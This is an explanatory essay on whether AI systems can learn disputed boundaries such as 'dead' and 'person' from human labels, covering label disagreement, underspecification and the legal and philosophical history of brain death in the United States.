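# Can AI systems learn disputed moral boundaries, such as "dead" and "person", from human judgments?

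## What it means to learn a boundary from human judgments

Developers teach AI systems many concepts by asking people to classify cases and training a model to give the same answers. This works well for concepts that nearly everyone agrees on, such as "bird". Moral concepts such as "dead" and "person" are harder to learn because people disagree about where to draw the boundary. An AI system that must not kill people needs both of these concepts.

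Suppose a hospital lets an AI system run some of its equipment, under the rule that it must never kill a person. One patient's brain has permanently stopped working after a catastrophic injury, but a ventilator pushes air into her lungs, her heart beats and her skin is warm. If the system switches off the ventilator, her heart will soon stop. Under US law, the system would not have killed a person, because she was already dead. "Brain death is legal death," said the neurologist David Greer in the American Academy of Neurology's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023). Her family may not see it that way. Relatives often find the diagnosis hard to comprehend, according to a clinical case report, *Familial Cognitive Dissonance in the Context of Brain Death*.

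Repeating the rule to the system would not help, because the rule contains the disputed words. The system needs a boundary between the cases a concept covers and those it does not. Whether human judgments can supply one is an open question. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued from a similar case that such boundaries depend on what people value.

### From labels to a fitted boundary

The standard method is supervised learning. Each case reaches the model as a list of features, meaning numbers that describe it, such as the pixels of a photograph or a patient's age. Annotators, the people who supply the answers, give each case a label such as "dead" or "not dead". Training then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In the notation of D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine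 Learning*, the goal is a function f, from inputs x to labels y, with a low value of

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer and E is the average over cases of the kind in the training data. Developers also hold back a random sample of the labelled cases and test the model on them after training. A model that had only memorised its training cases would do badly on this test.

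*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a moral question by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. For two of the three types of model, the researchers trained each model on 80% of one person's answers and tested it on the other 20%.

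A smaller example, with made-up numbers, shows what happens when annotators disagree. Ten annotators look at six patients, all on ventilators and all with a beating heart. The only feature is a score from 0 to 10 for how much brain function the patient has lost. (Medicine has no such scale.)

| Brain function lost | Annotators answering "dead" | Majority label | Share predicted by the fitted curve |
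|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | not dead | under 1% |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | not dead | 10% |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | not dead | 32% |
| 6 | 7 of 10 | dead | 68% |
| 7 | 9 of 10 | dead | 90% |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | dead | over 99% |

The curve in the last column is p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5(x − 5.5))). It is nearly flat at both ends, where the annotators agree, and steep in the middle, where they split. Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a yes-or-no boundary. A cut-off of 50% puts the boundary at a score of 5.5. But if treating a living patient as dead is nine times as bad as the opposite mistake, the system should treat a patient as dead only when p is above 90%. That moves the boundary to about 7, although no annotator has changed an answer. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the general point that the threshold depends partly on what the different outcomes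 are worth. The calculation also assumes that the share of annotators who answer "dead" is the probability that the patient is dead. That may be reasonable if there is one right answer and annotators sometimes miss it, but it makes little sense if they mean different things by the word.

Developers have usually discarded the shares and kept a single "gold" label for each case, often by majority vote, as *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes. In the table, this gives the patient with a score of 6 the same label as the patient with a score of 10. Accuracy on held-out cases barely reflects this loss. If 90 of 100 held-out cases are clear and 10 are divided, a model that gets every clear case right and guesses on the rest will score about 95%.

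Plank distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from what she calls human label variation, where more than one answer is plausible. This variation is common in the human preference data that developers use to train language models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those.

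### Why people split on borderline cases

A case is borderline when competent users of a concept disagree or hesitate about it even when they know the facts. A man 180 cm tall is a borderline case of "tall", and measuring him again will not settle whether he is tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases "inquiry resistant" and adds that it is usually unclear where the borderline cases begin.

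People can disagree about a case because they apply different cut-offs to the same criterion or because they use different criteria. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, illustrate this with sports. Someone who thinks a sport must be strenuous will accept hiking more readily than darts, while someone who looks for rules and competition will do the opposite. The researchers had 250 students judge 24 items for each of eight everyday categories, then fitted a statistical model that groups people by their pattern of answers. Different cut-offs alone did not explain the disagreement, since some groups also used different criteria.

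For "dead", the same split in votes can reflect different kinds of disagreement. The ten annotators in the table all went by brain function and differed only in how much loss they required. They split 7–3 on the patient with a score of 6 and voted 10–0 that the patient with a score of 10 was dead. If three of them were replaced by people who go by heartbeat, those three would answer "not dead" every time, because all six patients have a heartbeat. The vote on the patient with a score of 10 would then be 7–3, the same label distribution (the share of annotators giving each answer) as the original panel's vote on the patient with a score of 6. The original panel might converge if its members agreed on a cut-off, but no cut-off for brain function would satisfy the three who go by heartbeat.

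Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to pull such causes apart. They treat a label as a measurement that depends on several things:

label ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

The term μ_j is the shared reading of case j, and δ_ij is annotator i's stable departure from it. The other terms are the difficulty of the case for everyone (β_j), the annotator's general habits (ρ_i) and momentary lapses, such as those caused by fatigue (σ_ijt). The annotators who judge death by heartbeat have a large δ. Looking for one boundary makes sense if most disagreement comes from β. If most of it comes from δ, there are several boundaries, and averaging them may produce one that nobody holds.

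Chew and colleagues tried the approach on 500 items from a language task, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and reviewed the answers two months later. Most of the structured variation was between items when an error meant a departure from the consensus, but almost all of it was between annotators when an error meant a label that the annotator later rejected. So even on a question of logic, researchers have to decide what counts as the correct answer before they can measure error.

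### Three tests of stability

Saying that people's judgments are stable enough to learn from can mean that different people draw the line in the same place, that the line doesn't move over time, or that it settles kinds of cases nobody had considered.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested whether people agree with one another and with their own earlier answers about what belongs to a category. Thirty students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they kept to those answers. On in-between items such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. Since people disagree about borderline cases even for ordinary nouns such as "furniture", such disagreement is not by itself a sign of moral controversy.

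The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues tested whether people's answers to a moral question stayed stable over time. The 404 participants in the analysis each completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, and six comparisons between patients came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had some advantage over the other. This instability limits what a model can learn. Depending on the type of model, error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted than for the steadiest group. The researchers argue that a system should follow changes that come from rethinking and ignore those that come from tiredness, but the two could not be told apart from choices alone. Two weeks is also too short to catch the slower changes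 that come with new laws or a new generation.

Stability on new cases is the hardest of the three to measure because the cases that matter are the ones nobody thought to include. Philosophers call this problem open texture, an idea that *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) traces to Waismann's work of 1945. However carefully people define an everyday concept, a case may turn up that the definition does not settle. The related problem in machine learning is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later used on.

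Held-out testing does little to show which boundary a model has learned, because the held-out cases come from the same pool as the training cases. Imagine a training set from before ventilators, in which every patient has either both a heartbeat and a working brain or neither. One model could learn to classify patients by heartbeat and another by brain function. They would agree on every held-out case but give opposite answers about a patient on a ventilator whose heart beats but whose brain has stopped working, and nothing in the data would favour either answer. D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in working systems for medical imaging, language and other tasks. Models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, did equally well on held-out data but performed differently when tested under new conditions. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky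 and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" based on snow in the background.

More recent models have the problem too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models, which score an AI system's answers by how much people would prefer them. Strong models trained on labels from weaker ones could appear successful on test data similar to their training data, then fail on other preference datasets. Keeping the strong model closer to its original internal representations improved transfer to those datasets. Because the labels came from models rather than people, the experiment is better evidence about how a learned boundary generalizes to new data than about whether people have such a boundary.

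Passing one of the three tests does not imply passing another. Two doctors might each keep one definition of death for a whole career and apply it to every new case without hesitation, yet disagree with each other. A committee might be unanimous every year and still change its definition from one decade to the next. A society without ventilators might agree for centuries that death comes when the heartbeat and breathing stop, yet be unable to say whether a patient is dead if a ventilator keeps them breathing after their brain has stopped working.

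### Coma, vegetative state and two kinds of death

Four conditions come up repeatedly in disputes about death, and people easily confuse them.

A patient in a coma is alive but unconscious. Her eyes stay closed, nobody can wake her, and she shows no sleep–wake cycle, according to *Disorders of Consciousness*, a reference page from the American Academy of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation.

A patient in a persistent vegetative state is awake with her eyes open for part of the day but shows no sign of awareness. Her cortex, the outer part of the brain that thinking depends on, is severely damaged. Her brain stem, which controls breathing and other basic functions, still works well enough to keep her alive with good nursing. She is legally alive and usually breathes without a machine. MSD Manuals' *Vegetative State and Minimally Conscious State* lists "persistent" as a term no longer in use,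 and some doctors now say "unresponsive wakefulness", but the older name is common in court cases and surveys.

Brain death means that all functions of the brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. The patient does not respond to anything, has no brain-stem reflexes and makes no attempt to breathe. Her heart can keep beating if a ventilator supplies oxygen.

Circulatory death is the older and more familiar kind. *What happens in the brain when we die?* defines it as the irreversible end of circulation and breathing.

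On the made-up scale from earlier, a vegetative patient would fall somewhere in the middle, and the legal line for brain death would be at 10. So an annotator who calls the patient dead is either mistaken about the law or using "dead" in a different sense, perhaps to mean that the person she was is gone.

### Three senses of "person"

In the biological sense, a person is a living human being. In the moral sense, a person is a being whose interests count so heavily that killing it is ordinarily a grave wrong. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being that standing. Many Western philosophers have pointed to mental capacities. Michael Tooley, for instance, ties moral personhood to the ability to want one's own experience to continue. In many sub-Saharan African traditions, personhood depends more on relationships with others. A legal person is whatever a given law treats as a holder of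 rights or duties. Companies are legal persons, and where the law allowed slavery, it could treat human beings as property.

Most adults are persons in all three senses, so people seldom need to say which one they mean. Whether an embryo, a chimpanzee, a company or a patient with severe brain damage is a person depends on the sense. If annotators are asked whether a company is a person, some will say yes and others no, even if they agree about every fact and every moral question. Clearer instructions would remove that disagreement, but not a dispute about whether an embryo is a person in the moral sense, which is the sense a rule against killing mostly relies on.

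### What makes these good test cases, and where they fall short

Mistakes about death and personhood are grave in both directions. A system that draws the line of death too early may end a life, and one that draws it too late may keep a corpse on a ventilator that another patient needs. Both concepts also have long written records. Doctors and lawmakers have argued about brain death since at least 1968, when a Harvard committee proposed adding the loss of brain function to the traditional signs of death. The Uniform Determination of Death Act later put both criteria into a US model statute. The best reason to study these concepts is that technology has already produced new cases on which to test a learned boundary. Ventilators produced patients whom nobody had ever had to classify under the old definition, and the record shows what people did about them.

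That record differs from a training set, however, because courts mostly hear cases that someone thought worth fighting over, so the easy ones are missing. Judges and committees also weigh the consequences of their decisions for organ donation, inheritance or criminal liability, while an annotator just answers the question on the screen. And an official ruling can change the boundary it applies. Rane and colleagues write that societies use the legal system to "periodically redefine the practical boundaries" of their values, case by case. When a legislature adopts brain death, for example, it makes certain patients legally dead, whereas an annotator who answers "dead" is only reporting a judgment. Courts do keep better records of disagreement than most developers do. Xu and colleagues point out that a divided court issues one binding ruling and still writes down the dissents, which is the information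 that a majority vote over labels discards.

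## How law and medicine settled on a definition of death

For most of history, nobody had to say whether death was the end of the heartbeat, of breathing or of brain function, because the three failed within minutes of one another. As the President's Commission explained in *Defining Death* (1981), centres in the brain stem send the signals that make the chest muscles draw in air. If those centres stop working, breathing stops, and the heart soon stops too for lack of oxygen. The chain also runs the other way, since a stopped heart sends no blood to the brain. (The Commission was a federal panel that Congress had directed to study how the law should define death.)

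The heart beats without signals from the brain and will continue as long as its blood contains oxygen, which a ventilator can supply. By the end of the 1950s, hospitals had patients whose brains had permanently stopped working but whose hearts still beat. The French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described such patients in 1959 and called their condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

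Earlier doctors had disagreed about how to detect death. In 1740 Jacques-Bénigne Winslow argued that putrefaction was the only sure sign. People of that century so feared premature burial that inventors fitted coffins with speaking tubes. Better-trained doctors and the stethoscope eventually ended that dispute. Better instruments could not settle the new dispute, because doctors could know exactly which of a patient's organs were working and still disagree about whether she was dead.

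Organ transplantation made it urgent to define death. Surgeons began transplanting kidneys in the 1950s and hearts in the 1960s, and organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing through them. The ideal donor was therefore someone with a destroyed brain and a beating heart. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recalls the worry that these donors might still be alive and that removing their hearts would kill them. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead and must not cause death by taking them. Whether removing a beating heart broke this rule depended on the definition of death, which was not yet settled.

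### The Harvard committee

Early in 1968 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher persuaded the dean of Harvard Medical School to set up a committee on the definition of death. It had thirteen members, most of them doctors. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, 1968), gave two reasons for a new criterion of death. First, intensive care was leaving some patients with a beating heart and an irreversibly damaged brain, which placed a great burden on them, their families and others who needed the hospital beds. Second, the old criteria could lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplant.

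Both are reasons for wanting an answer, but neither shows that these patients are dead. The members wrote that any organ that has permanently stopped working is for practical purposes dead. That includes the brain, but they did not give the further argument needed to show that a person whose brain is dead is also dead. Truog makes a similar point in the Gazette interview, where he says it isn't obvious that someone who will never wake up is dead.

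They were much more exact about the tests. The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no movement during an hour of observation, and no effort to breathe when doctors turned off the ventilator for three minutes. The pupils had to stay wide in bright light, and other reflexes had to be absent. A flat electroencephalogram, which shows no electrical activity in the brain, would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

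The committee's tests only partly matched its reasons. It described the burden on patients with "permanent loss of intellect", which suggests that the mind is what matters. But its tests also covered swallowing, blinking and the drive to breathe, which a patient can keep after losing all awareness.

The law at the time did not equate loss of consciousness with death. In 1957 a car crash in Arkansas killed Hugh Smith and left his wife Lucy unconscious in hospital, where she died 17 days later. A petitioner asked the courts to find that the couple had died together, arguing that both had lost the "power to will" at the same instant. The Arkansas Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1958 and held that someone who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead. The Harvard committee discussed the case but still thought no new statute was necessary, since courts relied on doctors to say when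 someone had died. It did advise doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone the law still counted as alive.

People still disagree about how much the need for organs drove the change. The President's Commission played down its role. In the Commission's own small hospital study, only six of the 36 patients whom doctors declared dead by brain criteria became donors. But that figure reflects how hospitals used the criterion a decade later, so it is weak evidence about why the committee proposed it. The committee had named organs as one of its two reasons.

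### From Kansas to a uniform act

Legislators soon decided that a statute was necessary after all. Kansas passed the first in 1970, not long after its Supreme Court had reaffirmed that death required all vital functions to stop, even those maintained by a machine. The statute gave two definitions in separate paragraphs, one based on the heart and lungs and the other on the brain, and did not explain how they were related. The President's Commission thought the statute seemed to create one kind of death for most people and a more lenient kind for organ donors.

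In *Statutory Definition of the Standards for Determining Human Death*, Capron and Kass (1972) proposed a model statute that combined the circulatory and respiratory standard with the brain standard. Under the statute, which Capron later revised, doctors use the brain standard only when machines make it impossible to judge death by circulation and breathing. Seven states adopted some form of it.

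Other model acts followed. The American Bar Association's 1975 proposal mentioned only the brain, although nearly everyone dies when their heartbeat and breathing stop. In 1978, a national body that drafts model laws for the states published a Uniform Brain Death Act, which also covered only the brain but explicitly named the brain stem. The American Medical Association's 1979 bill restored the heart and breathing criterion alongside the brain criterion, and added long provisions to protect doctors from lawsuits.

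By 1981, 27 states had statutes on death, and the differences between them could affect whether a patient was pronounced dead. That February, doctors in Connecticut found that Melanie Bacchiochi had irreversibly lost all brain function. Her doctor could have pronounced her dead if she had been an organ donor, but the state's brain-death law applied only to transplantation, so he was unwilling to take her off the ventilator.

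Capron, by then the Commission's executive director, met the three drafting organisations in May 1980 to find common wording. The result was the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980), or UDDA. The two professional associations endorsed it over the following months, and the Commission recommended it to every state in July 1981. Under the Act, an individual is dead if her circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if she has irreversibly lost "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

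Doctors must make the determination by "accepted medical standards". The drafters said expressly that a persistent vegetative state does not count as death.

The new act uses "individual" rather than "person" because the law sometimes counts a corporation as a person. It refers to an organ's "functions" rather than its activity because scattered cells can stay active after the organ has stopped doing anything for the body. Several earlier acts had provided that a patient who met their criteria "shall be considered dead". The new act uses "is dead" because the Commission thought the older phrase might suggest that the law was calling someone dead who, by a wiser standard, was not.

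The Act leaves much of the definition of death open. The Commission borrowed Capron and Kass's distinction between four levels of definition. The most abstract is the concept of death, such as the end of the organism as a whole or the loss of personhood. The second is the general bodily standard, such as the loss of all brain functions. The third is the criteria that show a standard is met, such as absent reflexes, and the fourth is the bedside tests for those criteria, such as shining a light in the eyes. The Commission wanted legislators to fix only the bodily standards, because criteria and tests would change with medical knowledge and debate about the concept would lead down "arcane philosophical paths".

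The criteria did change. The Harvard committee had expected tendon reflexes to be absent, but doctors later learned that reflexes running through the spinal cord often persist or return after the brain has permanently stopped. A patient with these reflexes could fail to meet the 1968 criteria for death but meet later ones, with no change in her condition. It is also unclear who decides which medical standards are "accepted". The drafters had dropped the phrase "reasonable medical standards" because nobody could say who should judge what was reasonable, and *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2019) points out that the new wording has the same problem.

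The Act succeeded as legislation. Every US state came to recognise brain death in some form, most by adopting the Act or something close to it. An attempt to rewrite the Act in the 2020s failed.

### Different reasons for the same test

The Commission could leave the concept of death open because people with different concepts supported the same statute. The philosopher Daniel Wikler told the commissioners that a person ceases to exist when certain mental processes end. They did not adopt this view, but they took his advice that agreement on policy might be possible without agreement on the concept. The main view that conflicted with the statute was that life continues as long as blood flows. Rabbi David Bleich interpreted Jewish law this way, but Rabbi Moses Tendler held that it could accept the loss of all brain function as a kind of decapitation.

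The Commission based its reasoning on integration, the working together of the body's parts. The neurologist James Bernat and his colleagues Charles Culver and Bernard Gert gave this account its best-known form in 1981. According to *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2008), they held that the brain makes an organism function as a whole, and that without it, a body on a ventilator is "merely a group of artificially maintained subsystems". On this account, heartbeat and breathing were only ever signs of life, and a ventilator can produce them in a body that is no longer alive.

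Nobody can live long without a liver or skin either, and the Commission admitted that singling out the brain was a choice. It said it chose the brain because the brain regulates the other organs and because losing it quickly devastates the whole body. The second reason is a factual claim, and the Commission said that an adult's heart usually stopped two to ten days after brain function was lost, even with intensive care.

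In *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, Bernat (2023) still defends the account and thinks it exposes a flaw in the Act. If death is the loss of the brain's functions, there should be one criterion with two ways of testing for it. A stopped heart would count as death only because it leads to the loss of those functions. The American drafters kept two criteria, partly to reassure doctors that they could keep declaring most deaths as they always had.

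On the higher-brain view, brain death is death because it permanently ends consciousness, and the functions of the brain stem matter only so far as consciousness depends on them. Some supporters argue that thinking, feeling and relating to others make someone a person, so a breathing body that has permanently lost these capacities is no longer one. Others, including Wikler, appeal to identity. If someone remains the same individual over time because certain mental processes continue, she ceases to exist when they end, even if her body keeps functioning. The philosopher John Lizza describes what remains as a new form of life created by medical technology.

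This definition would also count permanently vegetative patients as dead, which is the main reason the Commission rejected it. Karen Ann Quinlan, one such patient, was still breathing unaided five years after doctors took her off a ventilator. The Commission refused to accept that she was as dead as a corpse and could be buried. It worried about people with severe dementia for the same reason. It also objected on practical grounds that doctors could not reliably tell when consciousness had gone for good. The President's Council later strengthened that objection with an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about a third of patients in a chronic vegetative state. Better brain scans might one day solve this problem, but they could not show whether a breathing body without a mind is a living person.

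Truog, the bioethicist Franklin Miller and the legal scholar Seema Shah hold a third view, that brain-dead patients are biologically alive but the law has good practical reasons to treat them as dead. On this view, brain death is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a particular purpose even though it isn't, much as it treats a company as a person. The fiction lets doctors stop treatment that can no longer help the patient and lets families donate organs. Supporters can keep both practices without claiming that a patient whose heart is still beating is biologically dead.

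The Commission had already ruled this out, insisting that its statute must reflect what people mean by death and not be "a mere legal fiction". The President's Council objected on moral grounds. If these donors are alive, surgeons kill them by taking their hearts, and the Council held that the only ethical response would be to stop. A defender of the fiction avoids the doubtful claim that these donors are biologically dead, but has to make the disputed claim that surgeons may kill some living patients by taking their organs, with their consent.

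### Long survival after brain death

The integration account implied that a body without a working brain would soon stop functioning as a whole, which doctors could check. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon published a review of more than a hundred documented cases in which brain-dead patients had survived for over a week. One had survived for more than fourteen years by then, and that patient's heart kept beating until 2004, over twenty years after the diagnosis. Shewmon found that survival depended more on the condition of the rest of the body than on the brain's condition.

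In 2001 Shewmon listed what brain-dead bodies can do without the brain's help. At least some of them heal wounds, fight infections with a fever, get rid of waste and maintain their temperature under blankets. Brain-dead children have grown and gone through puberty. Brain-dead pregnant women have carried fetuses, and a 2003 survey by Powner and Bernstein found eleven cases in which doctors had supported a woman's body for the sake of the fetus, for 36 hours to 107 days. Shewmon argued that a body's integration comes from all its parts working together and needs no single organ to direct it. He concluded that if brain death is death, the reason cannot be biological.

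Bernat and the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks replied that the cases were "anecdotes yearning for a denominator". Critics also suspected that some of the patients had never been brain-dead. That objection is serious, because a misdiagnosed case would have to be dropped from the evidence. The objection that the cases are rare is weaker, because Bernat and his colleagues had claimed in 1981 that the loss of the whole brain was perfectly correlated with the end of the organism as a whole. A few well-diagnosed exceptions are enough to refute that claim if healing, growth and pregnancy count as the work of an organism.

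It is also hard to estimate what proportion of brain-dead patients' hearts would keep beating for long on a ventilator. After a diagnosis of brain death, doctors normally remove the organs or switch off the ventilator, so the heart stops soon afterwards even if it might have kept beating with support. The neurologist Ronald Cranford thought that a proper study, which would keep many such patients on ventilators for months or years, would be morally indefensible.

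Bernat's later account is harder to refute with a list of functions. He now defines the organism as a whole as the unity that emerges from the natural interaction of the body's own parts, and he argues that machines can keep many parts alive after that unity has gone. His opponents generally agree that death is the end of the organism as a whole, but they think the organism has not ended in these patients. The two sides can therefore accept the same medical facts about a patient and still disagree about whether what remains is one organism.

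The President's Council reviewed the dispute in 2008 and accepted much of Shewmon's physiology. It gave up the claim that the brain integrates the body, but most of its members still defended brain death as a standard, on new grounds. They argued that a living organism preserves itself by dealing with the world around it. To do so, it must be open to its surroundings, able to act on them, and driven by need to get what it lacks. On this view, a patient who either breathes unaided or is conscious shows all three. A patient who has irreversibly lost both abilities no longer does the work that makes her an organism, even if a machine moves air through her lungs.

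This account explains why a paralysed patient who is awake on a ventilator and a vegetative patient who breathes unaided are both alive. Its weak point is the idea of need. The Council said the drive to breathe counts even when the patient feels nothing. But a body that fights off bacteria also meets a need by acting on something from outside, and Shewmon had shown that this can continue after brain death. The Council treated breathing as more fundamental, and someone who does not already share that judgment has little reason to accept it.

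A few members were not persuaded and drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had written in 1974 that nobody knows exactly where the line between life and death lies, and that doctors should therefore lean towards treating a patient as alive. Jonas did not object to turning off the ventilator. He thought doctors could justify it as ending futile treatment, without first declaring the patient dead.

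### What the labels leave out

Between 1968 and 2008, American institutions kept brain death as a test while their reasons for it changed. The Harvard committee barely gave a reason, the Commission relied on integration, and the Council replaced integration with the organism's vital work. In Britain, the neurologist Christopher Pallis defended a very similar test by arguing that Judeo-Christian culture identifies the soul with breath and consciousness. People who disagreed about what death is could all support the test because they expected it to give the right answer in the cases they faced.

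Suppose developers train a model on doctors' determinations of death. Each label records the result of a test, but the data don't include the reason behind the test. The table compares what the law and four accounts imply for five kinds of case, the last of which is imaginary.

| Case | UDDA | Integration by the brain | Consciousness | Vital work | Integration without the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
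| Heartbeat and breathing stopped hours ago | dead | dead | dead | dead | dead |
| Awake but paralysed, on a ventilator | alive | alive | alive | alive | alive |
| Brain death, body stable on a ventilator | dead | dead | dead | dead | alive |
| Permanent vegetative state, breathing unaided | alive | alive | dead | alive | alive |
| Brain death, with a machine doing all the brain stem's regulating | dead | unclear | dead | dead | alive |

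Most real data would come from the first two rows. At four of the hospitals in the Commission's survey, doctors could have used brain criteria before the heart stopped in only about 8% of deaths. The third row separates Shewmon's idea of integration from the other accounts, and the fourth separates the consciousness account. But integration by the brain and vital work fit the labels equally well in all of the first four rows. We therefore can't use those labels to choose between these two accounts, even if we add more patients of the same kinds, just as we couldn't use labels from before ventilators to choose between heartbeat and brain function.

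A machine that completely replaced the brain stem could lead the Commission's and the Council's reasoning to different answers. When critics suggested that intensive care simply replaces the lower brain, the Commission replied that no machine could perform the brain stem's many functions. It also accepted that an artificial substitute, such as a dialysis machine, can sometimes restore a body's unified working. If the imagined machine existed, the Commission could no longer give that reply, and someone who defined life by integration might have to call the patient alive. The Council would still call her dead, because the machine would be doing the work in her place.

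Even labels that favour one account can mislead. People may label a vegetative patient "alive" because they think a breathing human body is a living person, or because doctors can't be sure her consciousness is gone and should be cautious. The Commission gave both reasons. If a future scan could prove that a patient would never be conscious again, only the first reason would still support the label. A model trained on the labels alone would have no basis for deciding whether its answer should change.

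Developers could also ask annotators for their reasons. Those reasons would help developers find the cases where the accounts diverge, but would not show which account to follow, since careful people have written down their reasons for decades and still disagree.

The legal-fiction view is not in the table because it gives the same label as the law in every existing case. It differs over what the label permits. On that view, "dead" is shorthand for a decision that doctors may stop treatment and take organs, and it need not apply for other purposes. This matters when a brain-dead patient is pregnant. The UDDA's drafters left the question of life support in such cases to other laws, and doctors kept treating the women in the cases that Powner and Bernstein collected. A system that had learned from ordinary cases to switch off the ventilator once a patient was dead could correctly label such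 a woman dead and still be wrong to switch it off.

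## Where the definition of death is still disputed

The UDDA gave the states common wording, but it did not settle whether doctors need a family's consent to test for brain death, or what they should do if the family rejects the result. Families have since filed dozens of lawsuits to keep relatives on ventilators after doctors declared them brain-dead. Some doctors and lawyers think the standard tests do not check for everything the Act requires.

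### The attempt to revise the Act

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission set up a committee to revise the Act and invited more than 100 outside participants. By July 2023 the committee had drafted two alternative definitions of death for each state to choose between. The first kept the 1980 wording, and the second changed it in two ways.

It replaced "irreversible" with "permanent". The drafters explained that an irreversible loss cannot be reversed, while a permanent loss will not be reversed. Suppose a patient's heart stopped five minutes ago and she had refused resuscitation. Doctors might still be able to restart her heart, so the loss may not be irreversible. But the loss is permanent if her heart won't restart by itself and nobody is going to try to restart it.

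The second definition also dropped the requirement that all functions of the entire brain have stopped. Under the new wording, a patient would be dead if she was in a permanent coma and had permanently lost her brain-stem reflexes and the ability to breathe on her own.

States could add clauses for families. One required the hospital to try to notify the family before testing for brain death, and another gave relatives time to gather before doctors withdrew support. A third let people refuse in advance to be declared dead by brain criteria and required the hospital to comply.

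The US Conference of Catholic Bishops and the National Catholic Bioethics Center opposed the second definition. In a joint letter that Angelus News reported in July 2023, they argued that it amounted to "partial brain death" and would let doctors declare patients legally dead who were still biologically alive. They were content with the existing Act and wanted doctors to improve their tests to meet its standard. The neurologist Ariane Lewis, who took part as an observer, argued in Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer* that the law should instead name what doctors actually test for.

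Lewis also reviewed the comments that 41 organisations sent to the Commission between January and July 2023. According to a summary from NYU Langone, where she works, 34 of the organisations (83%) favoured revising the Act, but they wanted different revisions. Patient advocacy groups wanted to require doctors to get the family's consent before turning off the ventilator of someone they had declared dead, and medical organisations opposed this. Some religious and patient groups rejected brain criteria altogether. The 83% doesn't measure public opinion, because these organisations had a stake in the law. It is also weak evidence of agreement among them, since an organisation that favoured revision could want brain death to be easier or harder to declare.

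The Commission suspended the work in late September 2023 because it feared that views of death were too diverse for states to widely adopt a new version. The 1980 text is still the model.

### Hormones and "all functions of the entire brain"

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, controls the release of a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Without this hormone, a patient passes large amounts of dilute urine. Some patients who meet every standard test for brain death don't pass urine in this way, which suggests that their hypothalamus is still working.

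In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies published a guideline that lets doctors declare such patients dead. It requires a catastrophic brain injury, coma, loss of brain-stem reflexes and no attempt to breathe when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Doctors do not have to show that hormone release has stopped. The guideline remains in use, and *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* (Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train doctors.

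*Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) argues that this conflicts directly with state law. If "all functions of the entire brain" is read literally, a patient whose brain still regulates her hormones is not dead under the Act. The paper favors keeping the legal standard and making the tests more thorough.

The Academy's defenders rely on the Act's other sentence, which requires doctors to follow "accepted medical standards". Lewis and colleagues, defending the Academy, argued that the Act's drafters deliberately left the clinical criteria to the medical profession. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* recounts this argument and replies that it confuses criteria with tests. On the critics' reading, medical standards govern how doctors find out whether all brain functions have stopped, but don't let the profession decide that some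 functions don't count.

The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. "All functions" is part of the general bodily standard, which the President's Commission wanted legislators to set. But the tests used in 1981 did not measure hormones either, and the Commission knew what those tests were when it recommended the Act. The mismatch may therefore exist because the drafters chose their words badly, rather than because doctors later departed from what the drafters intended.

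Another defence is that the remaining hormone release is too minor to count as a function. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* calls this ad hoc, because defenders of this view give no independent reason why the pupil's response to light should matter and the control of hormones should not. Lewis says medicine has no established standard for deciding whether the brain has stopped secreting hormones, but the critics answer that doctors can check at the bedside whether the patient is passing unusual amounts of urine. That is a useful clue, though kidney trouble can also affect urine output. The lack of a good test is a reason to leave a function out of an examination, but it does not show that a patient who still has the function is dead.

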